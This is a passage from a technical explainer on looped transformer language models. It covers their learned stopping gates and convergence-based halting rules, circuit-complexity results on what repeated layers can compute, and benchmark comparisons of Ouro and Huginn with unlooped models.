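Here ℓ₁ is the prediction loss after loop 1, and so on. H is the entropy, which is 0 when one loop has all the probability and about 1.39 when all four have a quarter each. With β at 0.1, an even spread lowers the objective by 0.14. Putting all the probability on one loop therefore gives a lower objective than an even spread only if that loop's loss is more than 0.14 below the average of the four. Zhu and colleagues later halved β to constrain the gate less.

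The strength and timing of this term matter a good deal. When Mishra and colleagues trained small Ouro-style models with β at 0.1 from the beginning, the loops after the first changed nothing. They had to start with a weaker term and strengthen it once the model could predict text reasonably well. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that models given PonderNet-style training on binary addition often learned to stop at nearly the same loop every time, despite an entropy term. Training the stopping rule by reinforcement learning instead gave higher accuracy on problems outside the training range, with less variation between runs.

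Ouro's gate then went through a second stage of training, with the language model frozen. For each token, Zhu and colleagues measured I, the amount by which a loop had lowered the loss, and converted it into a target probability of continuing:

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. A loop that lowers the loss by 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, while a loop that brings no improvement gives 0.44. Because 0.44 is close to 0.5, the targets favor continuing after a useful loop more strongly than they favor stopping after a useless one. But exit probabilities accumulate, so two useless loops in a row would still bring the total exit probability above 0.8.

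Computing I requires the true next token, which the model doesn't have when it runs, so the gate has to estimate from the hidden state whether the last loop helped. Zhu and colleagues call the signal greedy because it considers one loop at a time. If a token's second loop prepared something for the third without improving the prediction, the target after loop 2 would favor stopping. A gate trained this way is better suited to steady refinement than to a plan whose benefit comes late.

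On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the second stage raised accuracy from about 64 per cent to 66 per cent at an average of 2.5 loops. With a fixed number of loops, accuracy was about 60 per cent at two loops and 67 per cent at four.

### Stopping when the answer settles

Huginn has no gate, so Geiping and colleagues instead use a rule that needs no training. They compare the predictions after successive loops and stop when they barely differ. If the probability of the most likely token went from 0.40 to 0.70 to 0.71, and the other probabilities had settled too, another loop would be unlikely to change the choice of token. The coda can make predictions after any loop because the number of loops varied randomly during training.

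A simpler test uses only the hidden state. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Ouro, stopping when the distance between two successive states fell below a set value. On MMLU, at an average of two to three loops, its accuracy was within one or two percentage points of that of the gate with second-stage training. A simple measure of how far the state has just moved therefore provides much of the gate's benefit.

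Both kinds of rule can beat a fixed count. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested a trained gate on Ouro and a convergence test on Huginn, using the GSM8K mathematics problems. At every average number of loops, each model was more accurate with its stopping rule than with a fixed count. Ouro still did well at an average of about 2.5 loops and Huginn at about 8. A convergence test needs two states to compare, so it can't stop the model after the first loop. In this system it needed at least three loops because the scheduling added another.

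An answer can settle and still be wrong, as happened in the small addition models of Yang and colleagues. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) describes a model with an extra output trained to predict whether the current answer is right. The computation stops when this estimate passes 0.5. This training needs a correct answer to check against, so it suits puzzles better than ordinary text, where many different next words may be acceptable.

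### Do harder tokens get more loops?

Some tasks need more loops than others. Huginn's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, settles after fewer loops than its accuracy on GSM8K. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that Kohli and colleagues also found a "staircase" relationship between the length of a chain of linked facts and the number of loops a model needs to reach the right endpoint. A stopping rule may still fail to give more loops to the tasks that need them.

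Ouro's gates track difficulty only weakly. If they tracked it closely, one would expect commas and other easy tokens to stop after one loop, and the number of loops to vary within a sentence. Across all their tests of the four released models, Mishra and colleagues found that nearly all tokens stopped after loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and practically none after loop 1. Most tokens stopped at the same loop as the token before them. In the models trained to write out their reasoning, a threshold of 0.3 stopped essentially every prompt token and about 80 per cent of the generated tokens after loop 2.

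Mishra and colleagues blame the entropy term, because it applies to each token separately. If the gate puts all its probability on stopping after one loop for a comma, the entropy is 0 and the whole bonus is lost, so training pushes every token towards the same spread of probability across loop counts. They changed the objective so that only the average distribution over a batch of tokens has to be spread out. Four tokens can then stop after one, two, three and four loops, each with probability 1, and their average is still even.

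Models of 160 million parameters were trained both ways on the same 20 billion tokens. With the batch-wide term, neighbouring tokens often stopped two or more loops apart, and commas and spaces were among the tokens that stopped early. But the evidence linking the number of loops to difficulty comes from reading a few samples, and no one has yet trained a large model this way.

Some evidence suggests that even Ouro's narrow choice is useful. Mishra and colleagues averaged the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores over six tests of mathematics, science and programming. It scored 48.9 per cent with two loops for every token and 61.8 with three. With the gate, it used an average of 2.3 loops and scored 58.5. Linear interpolation between the two fixed counts would give about 53 at that average. A comparison with giving the extra loops to randomly chosen tokens would be needed to show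 how much of this gain comes from choosing the right ones.

Stopping early saved no computation in Ouro's original code. If a token stops after loop 2, it has no keys and values for loops 3 and 4, but a later token that runs all four loops needs them. The code therefore ran every loop for every token, then used the prediction from the loop where the token was meant to stop. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens read the deepest keys and values that each earlier token computed. This worked without retraining and cut computation and cache memory by up to 30 per cent with little or no loss of accuracy.

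*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer link with difficulty. At each loop, the model adds to its input an average of all the vocabulary's vectors, weighted by its current prediction. Each loop has its own gate, because with a shared gate either almost no tokens stopped or all stopped at the first step. A penalty pushes roughly the smallest tenth of the gate values towards zero, and a token stops when its gate value falls below 0.0001. This lets the designers set roughly how much computation to cut while the gates learn where to cut it.

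In the 410-million-parameter version, tokens that stopped at step 2 had the lowest average loss, about 1.0, while those that stopped at step 4 averaged about 2.5. The model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. Loss didn't rise with every additional step, since tokens that stopped at step 1 had a higher loss than those that stopped at step 2.

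A high loss does not prove that a token needed more thought, because no amount of computation will help a model predict something like the next digit of a random telephone number. Graves noticed this in 2016, when he trained a network to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. The network took extra steps at spaces, commas and full stops, but not in the middle of arbitrary ID numbers, where its loss was high. Ouro's second-stage training uses a better measure of difficulty, which is how much the loss falls with another loop. Song and colleagues sorted tokens by loss alone, so their result doesn't show which tokens benefited from the extra steps and which were unpredictable.

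The benefit was also modest. The larger AdaPonderLM models used 3.7 to 3.8 times the computation of an ordinary model, compared with 4 times for the version that never stops early. In one test with 70 million parameters, a five-loop model with about a tenth of the work removed had a loss of 2.729, while a model with a fixed four loops had a loss of 2.728 and used less computation. Song and colleagues found that their gates beat two preset schedules with the same total computation. But the gates also chose which tokens to stop under those schedules, and only the number stopped at each loop differed, so the comparison tested the schedule more than the choice of tokens.

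### Running past the trained loop count

If each loop performs one step of a general procedure, a model should be able to solve bigger problems by looping more times, even more than it did in training. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) and Arpit Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained small recurrent networks on small mazes and short prefix sums, and the networks solved larger ones when they looped for longer. In the prefix-sum task, the network outputs 1 at each position where the number of ones so far is odd and 0 where it is even, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. Repeating a step that carries the running result a little further along the string can solve strings of any length, given enough loops. Geiping and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect looped models to learn methods and not just memorise answers, and they took input injection from it.

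In those experiments, people chose the larger number of loops. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) combined small image-processing networks with Graves's halting method so that the networks could set the number of loops themselves. It reports that the networks adjusted their computation to difficulty levels absent from training.

Language models have mostly not done the same. Zhu and colleagues ran the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro models for up to eight loops, although the final models had trained with four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The MMLU scores are for the base model, and the scores on the two sets of competition mathematics problems are for the version trained to write out its reasoning.

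| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

Accuracy on MMLU falls by only about two points between four loops and eight, while on the competition problems it roughly halves. One likely reason is that MMLU requires a single choice, whereas a written solution may run to thousands of tokens. If the extra loops spoiled one token in a thousand, a 5,000-token solution would average five spoiled tokens, any of which might ruin the answer. The two versions were also trained differently, so answer length may not explain the whole gap. The smaller reasoning model improved slightly with a fifth loop, from 71.6 to 72.3 per cent on OlympiadBench, before it too declined.

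Zhu and colleagues call loops 5 to 8 extrapolation, but Ouro trained with eight loops for its first 3 trillion tokens, until sudden jumps in the loss led the team to cut the number to four. The model lost whatever it had learned about the later loops over the remaining 4.7 trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that such models overfit to the loop count they train with. Although some results got worse with extra loops, Ouro's rate of harmful responses kept falling beyond the fourth.

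Huginn's performance instead levels off as its state converges. More loops then do little harm but no longer improve it, and a convergence test can end the computation at that point.

Ouro's gate can stop the model before more loops make an answer worse, but it can't extend the computation past four loops. It spreads the probability of stopping over those four loops, and the fourth gets whatever remains. So a token that needs six loops still stops after four, even if the prediction is very uncertain.

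## What repeated layers can compute in theory

The number of loops a task needs depends on how far a model can split it into parts that can be solved in parallel. Theorists study this by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a majority gate when more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits suit this comparison because features of a transformer, such as attention and numerical precision, correspond to a circuit's gate type, size and depth.

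### The limit on a fixed number of layers

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with majority gates whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, this is because an attention head adds up contributions from many positions at once, and a few layers of majority gates can compute the same sum. A 22-layer transformer therefore corresponds to a circuit whose depth is a fixed multiple of 22, regardless of input length.

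A problem can look sequential and still lie in TC⁰. Parity is an example, because majority gates can count. Part of the circuit tests, for every k at once, whether the string contains at least k ones, and the rest checks whether the largest k that passes is odd. The circuit's depth is the same for strings of any length.

Counting doesn't help when the order of the steps matters. Suppose someone shuffles five cups in a long series of moves and asks for their final order. This is an instance of recognising a regular language, a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in a single reading. Parity is another instance, but an easy one. Theorists believe that the cup problem, evaluating nested logical formulas and graph connectivity (whether a path links two points in a network) all lie outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved this, and the belief rests on the conjecture that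 certain classes of problems are distinct. Most of the results below depend on similar conjectures.

### Sixteen pointers in four loops

Take a short computer program that sets x0 to 7, x1 to x0, x2 to x1, and so on up to x16, which it sets to x15. To find the value of x16, one has to follow 16 pointers back to x0. A model that writes its reasoning can follow one pointer per step and write down x15, then x14, and so on, which takes 16 steps. (The names are in order here only to make the example easy to follow. With arbitrary names, nobody could skip to the end by subtracting.)

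A looped transformer can do it in four loops. In each loop, every position replaces its pointer with the pointer held by the position it points to. If f maps each variable to the one it points to, the positions together hold f at the start, then f applied 2, 4, 8 and 16 times after successive loops. The table shows four of the 17 positions. The last variable in the chain, x0, points to itself.

| Position | Pointer at the start | After loop 1 | After loop 2 | After loop 3 | After loop 4 |
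|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x16 | x15 | x14 | x12 | x8 | x0 |
| x14 | x13 | x12 | x10 | x6 | x0 |
| x12 | x11 | x10 | x8 | x4 | x0 |
| x8 | x7 | x6 | x4 | x0 | x0 |

In the third loop, for example, x16 points to x12, which by then points to x8, so x16 takes over the pointer to x8.

For this to work, the hidden state at each position must hold the position's own address and the address it currently points to. Attention uses the pointer as the query, the addresses as the keys and the stored pointers as the values, so one step looks up the next pointer. Because residual connections only add to the state, the block must also subtract the old pointer when it writes the new one. Each address needs 5 bits to distinguish 17 positions and 20 bits to distinguish a million.

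The hidden states must also hold the whole map, including pointers that the question isn't about. If the model updated only x16's pointer, every lookup would return an original pointer, and the model would need 15 loops. The loops therefore save time but take more lookups, 68 (17 in each of four loops) against 16 for the written chain. A single written token can't hold the map, because it can name only one variable and the map has 17 pointers.

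Following a number of pointers that isn't a power of two takes a little more storage. To follow exactly 13 pointers (8 + 4 + 1), the model needs a second entry that records how far it has got. It advances this entry when the map covers one pointer, four pointers and eight pointers.

### Loop counts that grow with the logarithm

Doubling also works for networks with many branches. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer can solve graph connectivity on n points in log₂ n loops, rounded up. The model keeps a table B with an entry for each pair of points, which at first records whether the two are the same or directly connected. At each loop it updates the table by the rule

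B(i, j) becomes true if, for some point k, B(i, k) and B(k, j) are both true.

If B covers paths of up to four connections, the next loop extends it to eight. The model runs 17 layers once, then two layers in a loop, and then a final layer. To check every combination of i, k and j for a network of n points, it uses n³ padding tokens, which are blank tokens added to the input as workspace. A network of 16 points takes 4 loops and 4,096 padding tokens, while one of 1,000 points takes only 10 loops but a billion padding tokens.

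Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can recognize a regular language by repeating a block of eight layers log₂ n times, where n is the input length, and then applying nine more layers. A string of 1,024 tokens takes ten loops, for an effective depth of 89 layers. The weights are the same for every input length, and the construction keeps the residual connections, which earlier work had removed.

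Writing the same number of tokens would not get a model out of TC⁰. Xu and Sato (2025) give a short argument for this in *To CoT or To Loop?*. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens, so log₂ n is 10, and the model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. It can write only 1,024 different texts. A circuit of fixed depth can compute in parallel what the model would do after each one, then select the text the model would actually have written. A larger vocabulary allows more texts, but their number still grows only as a power of the input length. The argument fails for loops because the hidden states of n positions can together take at least 2ⁿ values, far too many to try.

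*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works out what loops and padding can compute together. A padded model without loops can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so blank tokens add workspace but no depth. With log n loops, it can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, where circuit depth may grow with log n, and with (log n)² loops, exactly those in TC². Some problems seem to stay out of reach when the number of loops is any fixed power of log n. One example is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, where the gates can form a chain that includes almost all of them. Nobody knows a shortcut like doubling for this problem, though a model could still solve it with many more loops.

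These proofs use an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the best match, or divides it equally among tied matches. Real attention always gives some weight to the other positions, and a model that approximates the ideal well at one length may fail at a longer one. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that the results for padded transformers also hold for ordinary softmax attention. Numerical precision matters more than the form of attention, because if the number of bits per value stays constant as inputs grow, the model loses the equivalent of majority gates, and log n loops give only the smaller class AC¹.

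### Imitating a written chain of thought

Looped transformers can also simulate chain of thought, computing one token per loop. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove that for any ordinary transformer that writes m tokens of reasoning, some looped transformer gives the same output after m loops without writing any reasoning. The looped model receives m blank tokens after the input. In each loop, the block computes the next reasoning token, rounds the result to an entry in the vocabulary and moves it to the next blank position. A counter in the hidden state ensures that only the right position changes. The block needs a few more layers and attention heads than the original model, and a slightly wider hidden state.

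The theorem assumes that the original model always picks the most likely token. The looped model needs one loop for each token the original would have written, so replacing a hundred tokens takes a hundred loops, and each loop processes the input and all hundred blanks. With this construction, Ouro's four loops would replace four tokens.

The result shows that if a written chain of thought compares two plans, a looped model with suitable weights can make the same comparison in its hidden state, without writing it out. In this construction, though, the hidden state still encodes the text, with one token of reasoning at each blank position. The theorem gives no evidence that a trained model would organise its state this way.

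Saunshi and colleagues also prove that far fewer loops are enough when a task allows doubling. In the p-hop task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it and repeats this p times. A single layer can do this in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops. Sixteen hops therefore take six loops, two more than in the pointer example, presumably because the model first has to find the pointers in the text. Sanford and colleagues had already shown that unlooped transformers need about as many layers.

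According to Saunshi and colleagues, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Angeliki Giannou and colleagues, 2023) shows the more general result that looping can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Looped transformers as a family can therefore perform any computable task. But the number of loops has to grow with the program's running time, and a given model with a given input has a fixed amount of memory, while a Turing machine has unlimited memory.

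### Depth and size

Xu and Sato compare written reasoning with looping by drawing a computation as a graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation needs the result of another. Adding up 1,024 numbers in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes 1,023 additions, but the longest chain is ten additions long. Written reasoning records one result at a time, so it needs about as many steps as the graph has nodes. Each loop can carry out every operation whose inputs are ready, so looping needs about as many loops as there are operations in the longest chain. If every operation needs the result of the one before, the longest chain includes every node, and looping takes about as many steps as writing.

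A chain of thought also adds memory with each token it writes, whereas a loop adds none as it repeats. In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato therefore assume that the number of intermediate results needed at any one time grows at most in proportion to the input length. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they drop this assumption but allow a wider model, with its own weights, for each input length. The resulting theorems establish less about any single model than those of Merrill and Sabharwal, who use the same weights for every input length.

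Under these conditions, (log n)ᵏ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while the same number of written steps stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. However, a loop takes more computation than a written step, because it recomputes every position while a written step adds only one. Xu and Sato reply that written steps spend most of their time reading from memory, so the two take about equally long on parallel hardware. A comparison by total computation would be less favourable to loops.

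They also trained models on four tasks of known difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The edit distance task is to find the lowest cost of turning one string into another.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 moves, as with the cups | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
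| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Doubling predicts the jump in the top row. Four loops can combine only 16 of the 64 moves, which is not enough to tell much about the final order, while six can combine all of them. For edit distance, a correct method has to take account of the many ways to turn one string into another, because the answer depends on which takes the fewest edits. The test doesn't show how the trained model did this.

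A hidden state may have a further advantage when a search branches, because it can represent several places in a network at once. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof about graph connectivity, the problem of determining whether a path exists between points in a network. A transformer can solve it in a number of latent steps proportional to the number of points, while written reasoning would need a number proportional to the square of that. For 100 points, that means hundreds of latent steps compared with tens of thousands of written ones. The result doesn't show that a transformer can weigh branches against each other, because connectivity only requires determining whether some path exists.

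### What sampling adds

Written reasoning can make use of randomness, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Suppose the task is to estimate how many settings of 40 switches satisfy a set of conditions. There are about a trillion settings, too many to check. A model can write down a random setting, test it, repeat this a thousand times, and multiply the share that passed by the total number of settings. A deterministic loop can't draw random samples this way, because it goes through the same states every time it receives the same input.

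Xu and Sato turn this into a theorem about problems in which fixing the first part of an answer leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Map colouring is an example, since the uncoloured regions form a smaller map. For some of these problems, a model with sampled reasoning can estimate the number of solutions to within any chosen percentage, with high probability and in a reasonable number of steps. No deterministic looped model can match this, provided that some counting problems can be approximated efficiently only by randomised methods. In their experiments, sampled reasoning produced a graph's valid colourings with almost equal frequency, while the looped model repeatedly produced a smaller set of them.

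The assumption behind the theorem is less secure than the others in this area. Many complexity theorists suspect that deterministic methods can simulate randomised ones with moderately more resources. If they are right, the assumption is false.

Looped transformers can also use randomness. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), by Anej Svete and Ashish Sabharwal, defines looped transformers that receive random noise as an extra input. Huginn starts its loop from random numbers, but it is designed to reach a final state that doesn't depend on them, so this noise can hardly produce different samples. Any looped model that also writes its reasoning can sample tokens like an ordinary one.

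### From the theorems to real models

In all the results that go beyond TC⁰, the number of loops grows with the input. Nanbeige4.2-3B always runs two loops and Ouro normally runs at most four. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a looped model with a fixed number of loops is a special case of an ordinary transformer of the same depth, so both models remain in the fixed-depth class. Huginn could leave that class only if it had the right weights and a halting rule that reliably added loops as problems got longer. Increasing computation with problem length is easier with a chain of thought, because the model can write more when a problem is longer.

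But the number of loops needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the chain. If each loop doubles the number of pointers followed, 12 loops are enough for a chain of 4,096 pointers, and a model fixed at 20 loops could follow any chain of up to about a million. Ordinary layers can double too, so a single pass through 22 layers with the right weights could follow about four million. TC⁰ describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a model with a limited context may never reach the lengths at which the difference between fixed and growing depth matters.

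The constructions suggest how much extra layers might help. For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 4 log₂ n + 5 layers for strings of n tokens, with the logarithm rounded up, if every layer may have its own weights. That means 22 layers are enough for 16 tokens and 44 are enough for 512. (They give 107 tokens for 32 layers, but their formula gives 64 when the logarithm is rounded up.) Doubling the depth can therefore multiply the length of the problems a model can solve without changing its complexity class. Nanbeige4.2-3B has an effective depth of 44 but only 22 sets of weights, so this construction doesn't apply to it, and a looped model of that depth may handle only shorter strings.

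These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this with 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They trained models of 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest sequence on which each still had 95 per cent accuracy. Every 4.8 extra layers doubled that length, which is close to the four layers in the theory. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven tokens. This is good evidence that training can find methods that exploit depth, at least in the best of several runs. But none of the models was looped, so the experiment doesn't show that training finds a single block that works at every step.

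Xu and Sato's models did loop, but they needed a curriculum for some tasks, which usually means starting with easier problems. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports that even a minimal looped transformer with one attention head needs a specially designed training objective to settle reliably. The choice of training examples also matters. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simplified transformer learned to solve connectivity by taking powers of a matrix, a method related to the doubling above, but only when most of the training graphs were small enough for its depth.

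Repeating the layers of an ordinary trained model usually makes it worse. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for middle layers looped without retraining. In a toy network, a second application raised the average error from 0.015 to 2.88, and eight applications raised it to 335. Chen and colleagues obtained small gains on real models by limiting each repetition to a fraction of the usual change in the state. The repeated layers then approximate the state that a single application was trained to produce, so this use of loops differs from following a chain of pointers further.

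## What extra loops gain on tests

Whether loops are worth the extra computation depends a good deal on which ordinary model one compares the looped model with. Suppose a model runs 12 layers twice. An ordinary 12-layer model has the same number of parameters but does half the computation, so if the looped model does better, that shows only that running the layers a second time helps. A model with 24 separate layers matches the looped model in computation and depth but stores twice as many layers, so if the looped model does worse, the reason may be that it has fewer parameters. The first comparison matters to someone who needs a good model that fits on a phone, and the second to someone who pays for a data centre.

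Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that looped models must win the second comparison if researchers want to promote looping as a way to build large models. By their calculation, the larger Ouro model, with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, should be compared with an unlooped model of 10.4 billion, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The Huginn figure is too high because it multiplies all 3.5 billion parameters by 32, when only the core, with about 1.5 billion, repeats. Geiping and colleagues estimate that running Huginn takes up to as much compute as running a 50-billion-parameter model. A model of that size would still be much harder to match than the models of up to 12 billion parameters in their tests.

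### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Saunshi and colleagues made both comparisons with models trained on the same 250 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. Their reference model had 24 separate layers and a billion parameters. They also trained smaller stacks, once without loops and once with enough loops to reach an effective depth of 24 layers. The table gives some of their results. Closed-book questions require the model to supply a fact from memory, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The "primitives" are short artificial tasks that a model must solve from the prompt alone. All columns except perplexity show the percentage of correct answers.

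| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, only the middle 4 looped | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
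| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Every looped model beat the unlooped model with the same number of stored layers. Looping the four-layer stack closed about half of its gap to the 24-layer model on closed-book questions and about three quarters on maths problems. On the primitives, the looped stack beat the 24-layer model. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that looping helps reasoning more than memorisation. When they compared models at points in training where perplexity was equal, closed-book scores were about the same, but the looped model did better on open-book questions and maths.

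Extra loops may help with tasks that repeat one operation because the model has to store that operation only once. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers. A single layer got none of the sums right, but the same layer run 12 times got 99.6 per cent right, compared with 100 per cent for 12 separate layers. A trivia question, however, requires a fact stored in the weights, and running the same weights again doesn't add facts to them.

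The language-model results don't fit this explanation neatly. The 12-layer model that looped only its middle layers almost matched the 24-layer model on closed-book questions (11.0 against 11.2), but it lacked the fully looped version's advantage in maths. The position of the loop therefore seems to matter as much as having one. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the experiment described earlier, where moving the loop to the middle helped maths most. The two teams used different models, data and loop counts, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

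Another experiment by Saunshi and colleagues suggests why looping helps. They trained a model with 24 separate layers and added a term to the loss that pushed each block of four layers to have nearly the same weights as the next, and by the end of training the blocks were almost identical. This model did no more computation than the ordinary 24-layer one and had nearly the same perplexity (7.38 against 7.40), but it scored 36.4 per cent on the maths problems against 29.3, and 57.2 on the primitives against 47.5. So when a looped model beats separate layers at equal depth, it is probably because similar layers learn more general operations, not because the model takes more steps. The size of the effect is uncertain. With the term at a tenth of the strength, the primitives score was 42.5, below the ordinary model's, which suggests that these scores can vary by several points for reasons that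 have little to do with reasoning.

### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn's scores are the best-known evidence that more loops help on harder problems. With one loop it solved none of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, and with 32 it solved 42 per cent under the more lenient of two marking schemes. On OpenBookQA, where guessing gives 25 per cent, it scored 26.8 per cent with one loop and 38.8 with 32. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, it came close to its best score with only eight loops.

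The one-loop scores make a poor baseline, since training aimed at an average of 32 loops and the model rarely had to answer after one. Geiping and colleagues therefore also trained a twin with the same layers, data and set-up that always ran its core once. After 180 billion tokens, the comparison looked like this:

| Test | Twin, core run once | Huginn, 32 loops | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
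| GSM8K | 2.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| SciQ (recall of science facts) | 73.2 | 80.6 | 7.4 |
| ARC, easy questions | 46.4 | 53.6 | 7.2 |
| ARC, hard questions | 27.0 | 29.2 | 2.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 29.6 | 31.4 | 1.8 |

Geiping and colleagues say that the advantage is largest on harder tasks and point out that Huginn's GSM8K score is about five times the twin's. Measured in points, however, Huginn gained nearly as much on recall of science facts as on GSM8K, and it gained more on the easy ARC questions than on the hard ones. By the count given earlier, training Huginn also takes about eight and a half times as much computation per token as training the twin. The table therefore shows what loops add to a fixed set of weights, but not how a larger unlooped model would have done with the same computation.

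Varying the number of worked examples in the prompt gives better evidence that extra loops are linked to reasoning. On the hard ARC questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The questions stayed the same, so the later loops were apparently using the additional examples.

Geiping and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a version of OpenBookQA that supplies a relevant fact with each question. The fact raised Huginn's score from 38.2 to 49.2, and they suggest that the model can store few facts but reasons well about those it is given. But Huginn's gain of 11.0 points was no larger than that of some unlooped models. Pythia-12B gained 12.6 points from the same facts, and one of the OLMo models gained 11.6.

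Comparisons with other finished models are harder to interpret. Huginn scored 42 per cent on GSM8K, while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on more than three times as many tokens (2.75 trillion) scored 29 per cent. But Huginn's training data leaned heavily towards code and mathematics, and a later OLMo of the same size, trained on 4 trillion tokens of better-selected data, scored 66 per cent. Data differences this large can easily outweigh the effect of looping.

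The same caution applies to Ouro. Zhu and colleagues report that its 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter models match the results of leading models with up to 12 billion parameters. With four loops, the larger Ouro does about as much computation per token as an unlooped model with 10.4 billion parameters. Compared with the largest models it matches, it therefore uses roughly the same computation but much less memory, which is useful on a laptop. This doesn't show that four loops are a better use of computation than four times the layers, and Ouro's 7.7 trillion training tokens make it difficult to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

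Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments to find out where the advantage comes from. They conclude that looping improves a model's ability to manipulate the knowledge it has, but doesn't increase how much knowledge it can hold. This agrees with the results on the Pile. Answering a question can require both a stored fact and an operation on that fact, and looping improves only the operation.

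### Combining facts in new ways

To answer who is married to the performer of the song *Imagine*, a model has to find that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. In an ordinary transformer, earlier layers find the first fact and later layers find the second. If training has stored the fact about the marriage only in the early layers, the model can't retrieve it after identifying Lennon, because those layers have already run. A looped model runs the early layers again and can retrieve the fact then.

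In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts, so that they knew exactly what their models had seen. The facts linked 2,000 entities by 200 kinds of relation. The models trained on all 40,000 single facts and on about 274,000 two-step questions, but 5 per cent of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. The test asked two-step questions built only from these facts. A four-layer model failed completely when its layers ran once, but learned to answer when they ran twice. A model with eight separate layers, which does the same amount of computation with twice as many layer weights, scored zero however long it trained.

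Among the comparisons at equal computation, this one shows the clearest difference between looped and ordinary models, even though the unlooped model was larger. But the test was very unlike ordinary language. Each entity was a single token, and the skill appeared only after thousands of passes through the training data, whereas the models had memorised the training questions after about a hundred. Developers of large language models usually repeat their data far less.

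In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues used longer chains of facts and let the models run more loops in the test than in training. No model could handle chains much longer than those it had trained on with its usual number of loops, but some could with extra loops. Among models trained on chains of up to 12 facts, the one trained with six loops reached chains of 14, while the ones trained with eight loops and with random loop counts both reached 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from running longer. Even in the best models, too many loops reduced confidence in the right answer until the model chose a different one.

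Unlike Ouro, these small models solved longer problems when they ran more loops than they had in training. The gains are modest compared with what the theory allows, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the pointers in the earlier example were all in the prompt. Here the map is in the weights, where the model can't double it in the same way.

### The price of a loop

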